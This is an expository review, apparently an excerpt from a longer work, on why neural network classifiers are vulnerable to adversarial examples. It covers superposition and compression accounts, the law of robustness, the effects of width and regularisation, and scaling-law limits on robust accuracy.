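Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn superposition by themselves. Their model compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and tries to reconstruct it:

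$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and the ReLU replaces negative values with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model represented depended on their sparsity. When the features were often active, the model represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The ReLU, together with a slightly negative $b$, removed most of the interference.

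Without superposition, the weights from the inputs to the first output are $(1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. With superposition they are more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \ldots)$, and an attacker can use every $\epsilon$. Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations with a tenth of the average input's $L_2$ length. They calculated the best attack on each feature directly, because the ReLUs were usually at zero and this made gradient attacks work poorly (a form of gradient masking). Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. This fits the calculation above, in which the square of the largest possible shift is proportional to the number of features per dimension.

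Unlike accounts that blame overfitting, this one implies that more training data would not remove the weakness, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. It also predicts that robust networks should be less accurate, because they would have to represent fewer features. But Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

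### Compression as the cause

An earlier paper, *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019), also attributes vulnerability to a low-dimensional representation, but doesn't mention overlapping features. It considers a classifier that reduces an input of $N$ numbers to $M$ numbers, with $M$ much smaller than $N$, and classifies the input using only those $M$ numbers. To make an image $x$ look to the classifier like an image $c$ of another class, an attacker needs to change only the part of $x$ that survives the compression.

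If the compression is a random linear map, this part of the difference has a length of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{M}{N}}\;\|c - x\|_2$$

The theorem also subtracts an allowance for noise around $c$. Random noise is almost entirely in directions that the compression discards, so the classifier can tolerate noise nearly as long as $c - x$. A longer version, *Trust but Verify* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2019), calls this feature compression and gives the example of digit classifiers, which reduce 784 pixels to 10 scores. For these classifiers, the formula would make the attack 11% as long as the distance between the images, although the theorem requires a large $M$.

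Compression does not always make a network vulnerable, although Xie and colleagues call vulnerability an unavoidable consequence of it. A random map discards most of the difference between two classes, but a trained map can preserve it. With the data of Case A, a classifier could discard 10,000 coordinates and keep only $x_0$. The classes differ only in $x_0$, so an attacker would still have to cover half the distance between them, as much as for any classifier that treats the classes equally. Compression is harmful only if it shrinks the distance between classes or makes unrelated features overlap.

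### Does more superposition make a network easier to fool?

Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used the toy model to test whether superposition affects adversarial vulnerability and vice versa. They trained 30 models, each with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and varied how often the features were active from 10% to 100% of the time, because sparser features lead to more superposition. The attack added a little noise to avoid gradient masking, then took one gradient step.

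Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the models arranged features in opposite pairs. With Elhage and colleagues' original attack, the correlation was about 0.99. Changing the sparsity also changes the data the models are tested on, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the trend, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to attack.

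Adversarial training that weighted clean and attacked inputs equally reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In one comparison, the average overlap in a standard model was about twice that in a robust one. The robust models were often harder to fool than their remaining superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

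(The printed formula for features per dimension divides the sum of squared weights by the 100 features. Elhage and colleagues divide by the number of hidden units, and only that version gives features per dimension.)

Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so for such networks Gorton and Lewis tested only the effect of robustness on superposition. They took ResNet-18s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with various perturbation budgets, and fitted sparse autoencoders to them. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's output as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With the same number of active directions, the approximations were more accurate for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they know of no other explanation.

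Lower reconstruction error in a robust network has at least one other possible explanation. If the network's outputs vary in fewer dimensions, fewer directions can reproduce them, whether or not its features overlap. For example, an output confined to 30 dimensions needs no more than 30 directions. The lower error could therefore come from a simpler representation in which features are just as crowded relative to the dimensions in use. The claim that superposition causes vulnerability thus rests on the toy models.

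Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary directions were active. In the network's last stage, a repeated-step attack raised the average count from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. A single-step attack raised it only to 128. This evidence is only suggestive, because other kinds of unusual input might also activate more directions.

### Which features does adversarial training remove?

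In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features. In the same toy model, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than standard ones at four sparsity levels between 78% and 90%, a range Elimadi chose because the difference was consistent there.

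Elimadi then labelled 30 features as robust and 70 as non-robust in advance, multiplying the robust ones by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The standard network dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

The difference in amplitude is probably enough to explain this exact match. At 90% sparsity, an average input has a length of about 9.4, which makes the attack budget about 0.94. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker can change it by more than four times its largest value. A network that reproduces the feature also reproduces the attacker's change, with a squared error of up to about 0.9. Ignoring the feature gives an average squared error of less than 0.004, while ignoring a strong feature would give about 3. A network trained to minimise squared error under attack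 should therefore drop the weak features and keep the strong ones, even if both kinds overlapped equally with the other features.

Non-robust features in real classifiers differ from the features in the toy model. Ilyas and colleagues rescaled every feature to the same variance and asked whether it predicts the label after an attack. The toy model reconstructs its inputs and has no labels. The weak coordinates in Case B are jointly very useful for classification, so keeping them helps a classifier in a way that it doesn't help a reconstruction model. Elimadi acknowledges that the setup only approximates the original distinction and that the results can depend on the ratio of amplitudes.

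Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the retained ones, but the formula in the paper compares hidden units, not features. It uses $WW^{\top}$, which is 20 by 20 because $W$ has 20 rows and 100 columns. Overlaps between features are in $W^{\top}W$, which is 100 by 100. The formula may be a misprint, because the text describes comparing columns. Even if it is, a dropped feature has a weight vector shorter than 0.01, and Elimadi normalised the weights before comparing them, so the comparison depends on the direction of a vector that has almost no effect on the network.

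Adversarial training did not eliminate superposition here either, since the network still had to fit 30 features into 20 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had found that eliminating it in their model required training against attacks 80% as long as the input.

### Counting features in trained networks

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it in real networks too. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it sometimes does the opposite. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to a layer and calculated each dictionary feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

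$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Ten equally active features give $F = 10$, and $F is lower if a few of them dominate. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy models, where the true value was available, the measure correlated with it at 0.94.

Bereska and colleagues tested several kinds of network, including ResNet-18, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. When the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, adversarial training could increase the effective number of features while making the network more robust. They conclude that this contradicts the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. With harder tasks or less capacity, adversarial training reduced the effective number of features.

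The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because a network with spare dimensions can add features at right angles to the others without creating interference. In addition, $F$ measures how evenly activation is spread over the dictionary, not how much the directions overlap, so it can rise while interference falls. The result still rules out the prediction that robust networks always represent fewer features.

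### Predicting an attack from overlapping directions

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism on classifiers. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. They could therefore recompute the correct label after an attack and count an error only when the classifier's answer differed from it.

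The network first computes $h = W_e x$, with $m$ dimensions, and then a score $w_c \cdot h$ for each class $c$. If $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class directions $w_c$ cannot all be at right angles. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap between the scores of a target class $t$ and the original class $s$ by

$$(w_t - w_s)^{\top} W_e\, \delta = \delta \cdot \big(W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)\big)$$

For a fixed $L_2$ length, a dot product is largest when its two vectors point in the same direction, so the best perturbation is proportional to $W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$. In the trained networks, the inputs for class $i$ entered $h$ roughly along $w_i$, so the attack changes those inputs in proportion to $w_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$. If all class directions were at right angles, the attack would change only the evidence for $s$ and $t$, but when they overlap, it also changes the evidence for other classes.

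Perturbations found by repeated gradient steps closely matched the formula. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions scored 0.00. Adding a ReLU to the output made little difference. The formula is the gradient of the score gap and holds for any linear network, so the match alone is not evidence for superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point.

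Changing the amount of compression gives better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any perturbation size tested. Any perturbation that changed the prediction also changed the correct label.

Adding dimensions also gives the network more capacity, so Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of classes per dimension separately from the number of dimensions. The table shows robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.2.

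| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy falls steeply along each row. The growing number of classes cannot be the only reason, because the network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions reached 87.2%, while the one with 8 classes in 2 dimensions reached 11.1%. At two or more classes per dimension, the network with more dimensions was always more robust, perhaps partly because higher dimensions leave more room between directions. Eight directions spread evenly in a plane are 45 degrees apart, while 20 directions in five dimensions can all be at least 60 degrees apart.

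Without superposition, the wider network did slightly worse, perhaps because its task had five classes instead of two.

### Why attacks transfer

The formula also suggests that a perturbation should transfer between two networks whose internal directions differ only by a rotation. Rotating all the directions leaves their overlaps unchanged, so both networks have the same best perturbation. To test this, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts and varied the correlations between inputs.

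When the inputs were independent, networks arranged their classes differently from one another, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When pairs of inputs tended to be active together, the arrangements were more similar and 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. In these small networks, the data determine how features overlap, which determines whether an attack transfers.

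This adds to the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues that attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features. Two networks may represent the same features but arrange them differently, and an attack based on one arrangement can then fail on the other.

For image classifiers, the evidence is less direct. Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts arranged their classes similarly, with related classes such as cats and dogs close together. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy was close to 100%, the classes were about equally far apart, and their order varied at random. Shared overlaps between classes therefore could not explain the transfer of adversarial perturbations between such accurate networks, and any shared overlaps would have to be in earlier layers.

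### Bottlenecks in image classifiers

To test on real images, Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer, or bottleneck, before the class scores of a vision transformer. For each successful attack, they used input gradients to calculate how strongly the perturbation pushed towards each class. They compared these values with the prediction $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$, leaving out the original and target classes because their values follow from the attack's aim.

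The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, including a replication with ResNet-50. Robust accuracy is measured with an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Transformer, clean accuracy | Transformer, robust accuracy | Transformer, correlation | ResNet-50, clean accuracy | ResNet-50, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 | 94.5% | 0.80 |
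| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 | 96.6% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 | 96.3% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 | 97.2% | 0.33 |

The narrower the bottleneck, the better the overlaps predicted which other classes an attack affected. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". Lost accuracy is unlikely to explain this trend. The transformer lost over 30 points of accuracy at the narrowest bottleneck, but ResNet-50 lost less than 3 and showed the same trend.

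Geometry explains part of the trend. To first order, a perturbation changes the score of class $c$ by $w_c \cdot \Delta h$, where $\Delta h$ is the change in the bottleneck's output, so the correlation is high when $\Delta h$ points roughly from the original class to the target. A successful attack has few other directions to move in when the bottleneck has two dimensions, but with ten it can also move in many unrelated directions.

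A wider bottleneck hardly protected the transformer, whose robust accuracy was between 11.5% and 13.8% at every width. Of the images it labelled correctly without an attack, it still labelled about 20% correctly under attack with two dimensions and about 15% with ten, even though the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, so Stevinson and colleagues cite the flat robust accuracy as evidence that vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity. But the same figures are also evidence that overlap between classes is not the main cause of vulnerability in these networks, although it influences which classes an attack affects.

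That could still be superposition in earlier layers, where nobody knows the features in advance. In an initial test, Stevinson and colleagues attacked CLIP and replaced one layer's output with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder had 49,152 directions for the layer's 768 dimensions. The attacks had reduced accuracy on the selected images from 100% to 0%, and the reconstruction raised it to only 1% or 2% at three of the four layers tested. At the last layer, it raised accuracy to 11% but also lowered accuracy on unattacked images to 86%.

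A dictionary learned from ordinary images therefore preserves most of the harmful change. This is the same kind of test as the DFKI filter, but applied inside the network. It has the same weakness, because any sufficiently accurate copy would preserve the attack.

### Weight decay and low rank

A layer can use fewer dimensions than it has. Training often produces low-rank representations, in which the outputs vary in only a few directions, and weight decay strengthens this tendency. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers without a bottleneck on CIFAR-10 and increased weight decay from 0.1, their usual setting, to 2.0. The effective dimension, defined as the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the layer's 384 outputs, fell from 29 to 6. The correlation between predicted and actual attack effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

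They suggest that standard regularisation may inadvertently make networks vulnerable. The correlations show that strong weight decay changes the form of attacks, but not that attacks succeed more often. In the bottleneck experiments, the same correlation rose steeply while robust accuracy hardly changed. Melamed and colleagues found a reason to expect weight decay to make networks less vulnerable, because it removes initial weights that an attacker could otherwise exploit. The net effect may depend on the strength of the decay, and measuring it would require testing robust accuracy at each setting.

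Earlier studies cited by Stevinson and colleagues also link low-rank weights to vulnerability, but through amplification. A low-rank layer can amplify some directions far more than others, and an attacker can use the most amplified ones. But rank alone does not determine an attack. Suppose a rank-2 network represents three classes in two dimensions, with the first two along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If the third lies along $(1, 1)$, it overlaps equally with both, and the best attack from the first class to the second does not change the third class's inputs. If the third lies along $(1, -1)$, the same attack changes those inputs strongly.

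Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. An attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. They expect superposition to matter most when capacity is limited. Shi and colleagues also consider the link established in controlled examples, but its importance in ordinary deep networks unresolved.

### How much do neurons mix concepts?

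Researchers came to suspect superposition partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that such responses in InceptionV1 were due to flaws in its architecture and weak tools for studying it, not superposition. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

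The essay also estimates, more broadly, that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Two studies from the following month support this view. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents neurons as sparse, predictable units that people can describe concisely. Lewis, one of its co-authors, had argued a year earlier that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a language model's neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

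*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each token, or piece of text, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

These findings weaken one reason for believing in superposition, but they do not rule out interference. As Shi and colleagues explain, neurons can respond to several things even when all feature directions are at right angles, if those directions do not line up with individual neurons. But in the transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained, each block has 1,536 neurons that add their results to a shared representation of 384 dimensions, so their output directions could not all be at right angles even if every neuron had a single job. Similarly,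 a standard ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet scores from 512 numbers, so the directions for those scores cannot all be at right angles.

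## Are larger networks harder to fool?

Capacity in this section means a network's size, measured by its parameter count, its width (the number of units or filters in each layer) and its depth (the number of layers). It is distinct from superposition, which concerns how many features a layer represents per dimension. The effect of size on how easily a network is fooled depends heavily on whether the network trains on clean images or attacked ones.

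### Small and large networks under both kinds of training

Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny convolutional network for handwritten digits and repeatedly doubled the number of filters and hidden units. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also compared a CIFAR-10 ResNet with a version ten times as wide, this time limiting the attacker to changes of 8/255 per pixel.

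Under ordinary training, larger networks resisted single-step attacks better, especially when the perturbations were small, but the benefit was slight at the full perturbation budget. A digit network 16 times as wide as the first one labelled 99.2% of clean digits correctly, but only 6.4% after one gradient-sign step.

Under adversarial training, the smallest networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training made them accurate. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) restates the digit results by parameter count. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, the level of guessing, to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. Against a stronger attack with 20 random starts, a network of the larger size had a robust accuracy of 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, the wide network reached a robust accuracy of 45.8%, while its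 clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

Mądry and colleagues explain the need for size geometrically. A boundary that keeps its distance from every example may have to bend more than one that only separates them. Suppose two examples of class one lie at $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, and one example of class two lies at $(0, -0.5)$. The horizontal line at height $-0.25$ separates the classes. Now let an attacker move each coordinate by up to 0.4. The class-one examples can reach $(-2, -0.4)$ and $(2, -0.4)$, and any straight line with both of these points on one side also has their midpoint, $(0, -0.4)$, on that side. But the class-two example can reach that midpoint too, so no straight line is robust. Two vertical lines, at $-1$ and $1$, still separate the classes after any such attack. A network with one hidden layer needs only one ReLU unit for the horizontal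 line, but at least two for the two vertical lines.

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) disputes the advice to increase capacity. It examines the filters in Mądry and colleagues' published robust networks and argues that these networks do not use the capacity they already have. This is a fair objection to treating parameter count as a measure of the capacity a trained network needs. But extra capacity could still make training easier, even if the trained network does not use much of it.

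### Does size help without adversarial training?

Later work on ordinary training also found modest benefits from network size that depended on the attack. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) varied the number of filters in a small convolutional network. Larger versions withstood gradient-based attacks more often but did no better against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network. The larger networks may therefore have had smaller loss gradients without a decision boundary farther from the inputs.

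In *The Price of Robustness*, Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) estimated the distance to the boundary directly, by enlarging an adversarial perturbation of each image until the network's label changed. They used networks of increasing width, each trained on clean digits or CIFAR-10 images until it fitted at least 99% of its training set. The average distance grew with width and then levelled off. This result is compatible with a robust accuracy close to zero, because a standard attack can still succeed on most images even when the average distance rises.

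Size seems to help more when the changes are visible and the attacker does not use the network's gradients. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on images with geometric masks, altered objects, ordinary corruptions and changes of artistic style. The share of successful attacks fell by an average of 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size and 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training data. Larger models also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59), so each figure probably includes some of the other factor's effect. They did not test worst-case perturbations within a small size limit.

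### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under certain conditions, a small network cannot both fit its training data closely and respond smoothly to every input. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope between any two inputs:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

If the output is 1 for one class and $-1$ for the other, an attacker must move the input by at least $2/\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ to change the output from one value to the other. A small Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees robustness under the $L_2$ norm.

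Suppose a network with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples, each with $d$ input values. The law of robustness states that, with high probability,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The symbol $\gtrsim$ hides constants, logarithmic terms and a factor for how closely the network fits the data. The law rests on these assumptions:

- **Independent examples.** Each example is a separate draw from the same distribution, with inputs scaled to a typical length of about 1.
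- **Noisy labels.** The input does not fully determine the label. The network fits the data below the noise level, meaning that its average squared error on the training set is smaller than the variance of this noise, so it must have memorised some of the noise.
- **Isoperimetry.** Any function with a limited slope is nearly constant over most of the inputs. This holds for normally distributed data and for points spread evenly over a sphere. A mixture of such distributions need not have this property itself, but the law covers mixtures too.
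- **Well-behaved parameters.** The parameters are not extremely large, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly.

The proof begins with a single function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen before anyone draws the data. Suppose the labels are random, $1$ or $-1$. By isoperimetry, $f$ stays close to its average on most inputs, so it cannot often be near both labels. For at least one of them, the chance that $f$ matches it at a random input is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance of fitting all $n$ examples is then about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, if we ignore logarithmic terms. The chance that any of them fits is at most about

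$$e^{\,p - nd/L^2}$$

which is negligible unless $L^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

MNIST has $n = 60{,}000$ training images with $d = 784$ pixels each, so $nd$ is about 47 million. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is about $\sqrt{784} = 28$ with as many parameters as examples, about 4 with 3 million parameters, and 1 with 47 million. Fitting the data takes only about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$. Bubeck and Sellke also show that $nd$ parameters are roughly enough in principle, because a function can have a smooth bump of the right height at each example, and storing the example's position and label takes $d + 1$ numbers.

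However, Mądry and colleagues' digit networks were fairly robust with far fewer than 47 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing 784 with the number of dimensions in which digits really vary. Values from 15 to 150 give roughly 1 to 10 million parameters, which overlaps with the observed range of 200,000 to 3 million. They call this comparison highly speculative. The law concerns training error and $L_2$ distance, while the experiments measured accuracy on new images under an $L_\infty$ budget. Digit labels also contain little noise.

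"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that robust networks for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the largest robustly trained ones had 100 million to a billion. This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension of the data, which the paper puts a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values. The paper also cites an estimate of about 40 dimensions for ImageNet. Multiplying that by its figure of 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, which existing networks already had. We therefore can't use the law to determine whether ImageNet networks are too small until someone measures the relevant dimension.

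Recent proofs have strengthened the theory but have not settled that problem. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removed the limit on parameter size for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, though its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Such networks need roughly one hidden unit per training example to be smooth. The limit cannot simply be dropped for deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke built three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law.

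Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, showed that the law holds under a weaker form of isoperimetry and extended it to networks with several outputs. But the factor $d$ still requires some such condition. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition, and one of its bounds is of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. For MNIST, about 60,000 parameters would be enough to satisfy that bound, compared with 47 million under the original law.

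### Why enough parameters do not guarantee robustness

The law sets a minimum for the Lipschitz constant. Adding parameters lowers this minimum, but training may still find a function with a much larger constant. The theorems of Melamed and colleagues on leftover initial weights give an example. Their lower bound on the gradient perpendicular to the data depends on the share of hidden units that are active, so doubling the width without changing that share does not reduce the bound.

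Peter cites further evidence from simplified models. Random-feature models, which keep their first layer random and train only the output weights, remained sensitive to perturbations however large the models were. Another idealised kind of network became robust once $p$ reached about $nd$. Whether a given number of parameters is enough for robustness therefore depends on the network's design.

The law can also overstate the danger. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while having an extremely small slope on average. For a classifier, multiplying all the scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing a single label. Von Berg and colleagues avoid this problem by proving a version for the average distance to the boundary. If $p$ is at least $n$, a classifier that fits noisy data has an average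 distance of at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

When $p = n$ and the images are the size of MNIST's, that is about 1/28 of an image's typical length. Here too, a larger $p$ allows a larger distance but does not by itself produce one.

The law also doesn't apply to a network whose training stops before it memorises noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping could avoid the need for a huge model, and cite experiments in which it improved robustness. Training a huge network and then compressing it into a small one doesn't help, because the small network is subject to nearly the same bound.

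### Wider networks need stronger regularisation

Adversarial training does not automatically make good use of extra width. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, split robust accuracy into two requirements: the network labels the image correctly, and no perturbation within the budget changes that label. Perturbation stability is their term for the share of images that meet the second requirement, whether or not the label is correct.

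They trained a 34-layer WideResNet, a widened version of ResNet, on CIFAR-10 at several widths. Their loss adds a penalty for the damage an attack does, with a strength $\lambda$:

$$L(x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big[ L(x+\delta, y) - L(x, y) \big]$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES, a popular variant, instead penalises the difference between the network's predictions before and after the attack. The table compares the narrowest network with one ten times as wide. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of correctly labelled images that the network still labels correctly after the attack.

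| Method and $\lambda$ | Width | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Stability | Correct images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 6 | 1 | 76.26% | 47.81% | 69.33% | 62.7% |
| TRADES, 6 | 10 | 84.90% | 54.18% | 67.25% | 63.8% |
| TRADES, 18 | 1 | 70.13% | 47.02% | 74.63% | 67.0% |
| TRADES, 18 | 10 | 82.21% | 56.43% | 72.04% | 68.6% |
| Adversarial training, 1 | 1 | 77.30% | 47.99% | 66.48% | 62.1% |
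| Adversarial training, 1 | 10 | 85.62% | 50.12% | 61.62% | 58.5% |
| Adversarial training, 2 | 1 | 69.67% | 47.44% | 72.73% | 68.1% |
| Adversarial training, 2 | 10 | 85.41% | 55.78% | 65.71% | 65.3% |

The wide network has lower stability in every pair, and Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations. This conclusion seems too strong for TRADES, because stability also counts wrong labels that an attack leaves unchanged, and a more accurate network has fewer of those. At $\lambda = 6$, these stable mistakes made up 21.5% of all images for the narrow network and 13.1% for the wide one, a drop larger than the fall in stability. Attacks were slightly less likely to change a correct label in the wide network than in the narrow one, though they were more likely to under Mądry and colleagues' method.

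The advice to use a larger $\lambda$ for wider networks holds for both methods. The best $\lambda$ for TRADES was 9 at width 1, 12 at width 5 and 18 at width 10. Researchers had usually tuned $\lambda$ on small networks and reused it on large ones, which lowered the widest network's robust accuracy by about 2 points. At $\lambda = 6$, that network did slightly worse than the one of width 5.

Wu and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the input gradient that grows with the square root of the width, and measured larger gradients in wider networks during training. This is consistent with the law of robustness, because the law concerns the smoothest function a network of a given size could represent, while their result concerns the functions training tends to find.

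### Where to put the parameters

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* that extra layers can help or hurt robustness, depending on their position. A WideResNet stacks its blocks in three stages, with five blocks per stage in the standard version. The researchers gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10.

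Parameter count predicted robustness poorly. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than others with 20 million, and networks of about 20 million differed by about 6 points. The most robust network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. It had half the parameters of the standard design, which ranked 45th.

Making the last stage narrower worked as well as making it shallower. Reducing that stage's width from 10 to 4 gave a network with 17 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 54.99%, compared with about 52% for the standard design. But removing the last stage lowered robust accuracy by 2 points, and cutting the earlier stages generally lowered it too. Huang and colleagues suggest that early layers need capacity to learn the attacked images, while the last stage more directly affects how strongly the output responds to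 a perturbation.

They then scaled the whole narrowed network up and down. Enlarging it from 1 million to 4 million parameters raised robust accuracy from 50.90% to 54.07%. A further increase to 68 million added only 1.3 percentage points.

Placing parameters well helps slightly. Huang and colleagues compared networks of about 67 million parameters with and without the new proportions, using AutoAttack, the standard collection of strong attacks. The new proportions raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the training method. Training the ordinary design on 500,000 additional images helped far more, raising its accuracy from at most 51.83% to 60.96%.

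### How far can scaling go?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, increased network size and data together. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, produced by generators of varying quality. For a network with $N$ parameters and $D$ training images, they fitted the loss under attack with

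$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and data. $B$ and $E$ are larger when the synthetic images are poorer.

With good synthetic images, the fit implies that network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate. Earlier record-holding networks were too large for their data. A network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about 1 point after training with the same amount of computation but more data. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached a record 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, with 93.68% on clean images.

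The fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy even with perfect synthetic data. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, whereas the record network used a little over $10^{21}$. This extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is uncertain and assumes the same architecture and training method. It still shows that scaling up the 2024 method alone is not a practical solution.

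To find out why the curves level off, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. They labelled about 64% correctly on average. If people also correctly labelled every image the network got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the fitted limit. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. Without these, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

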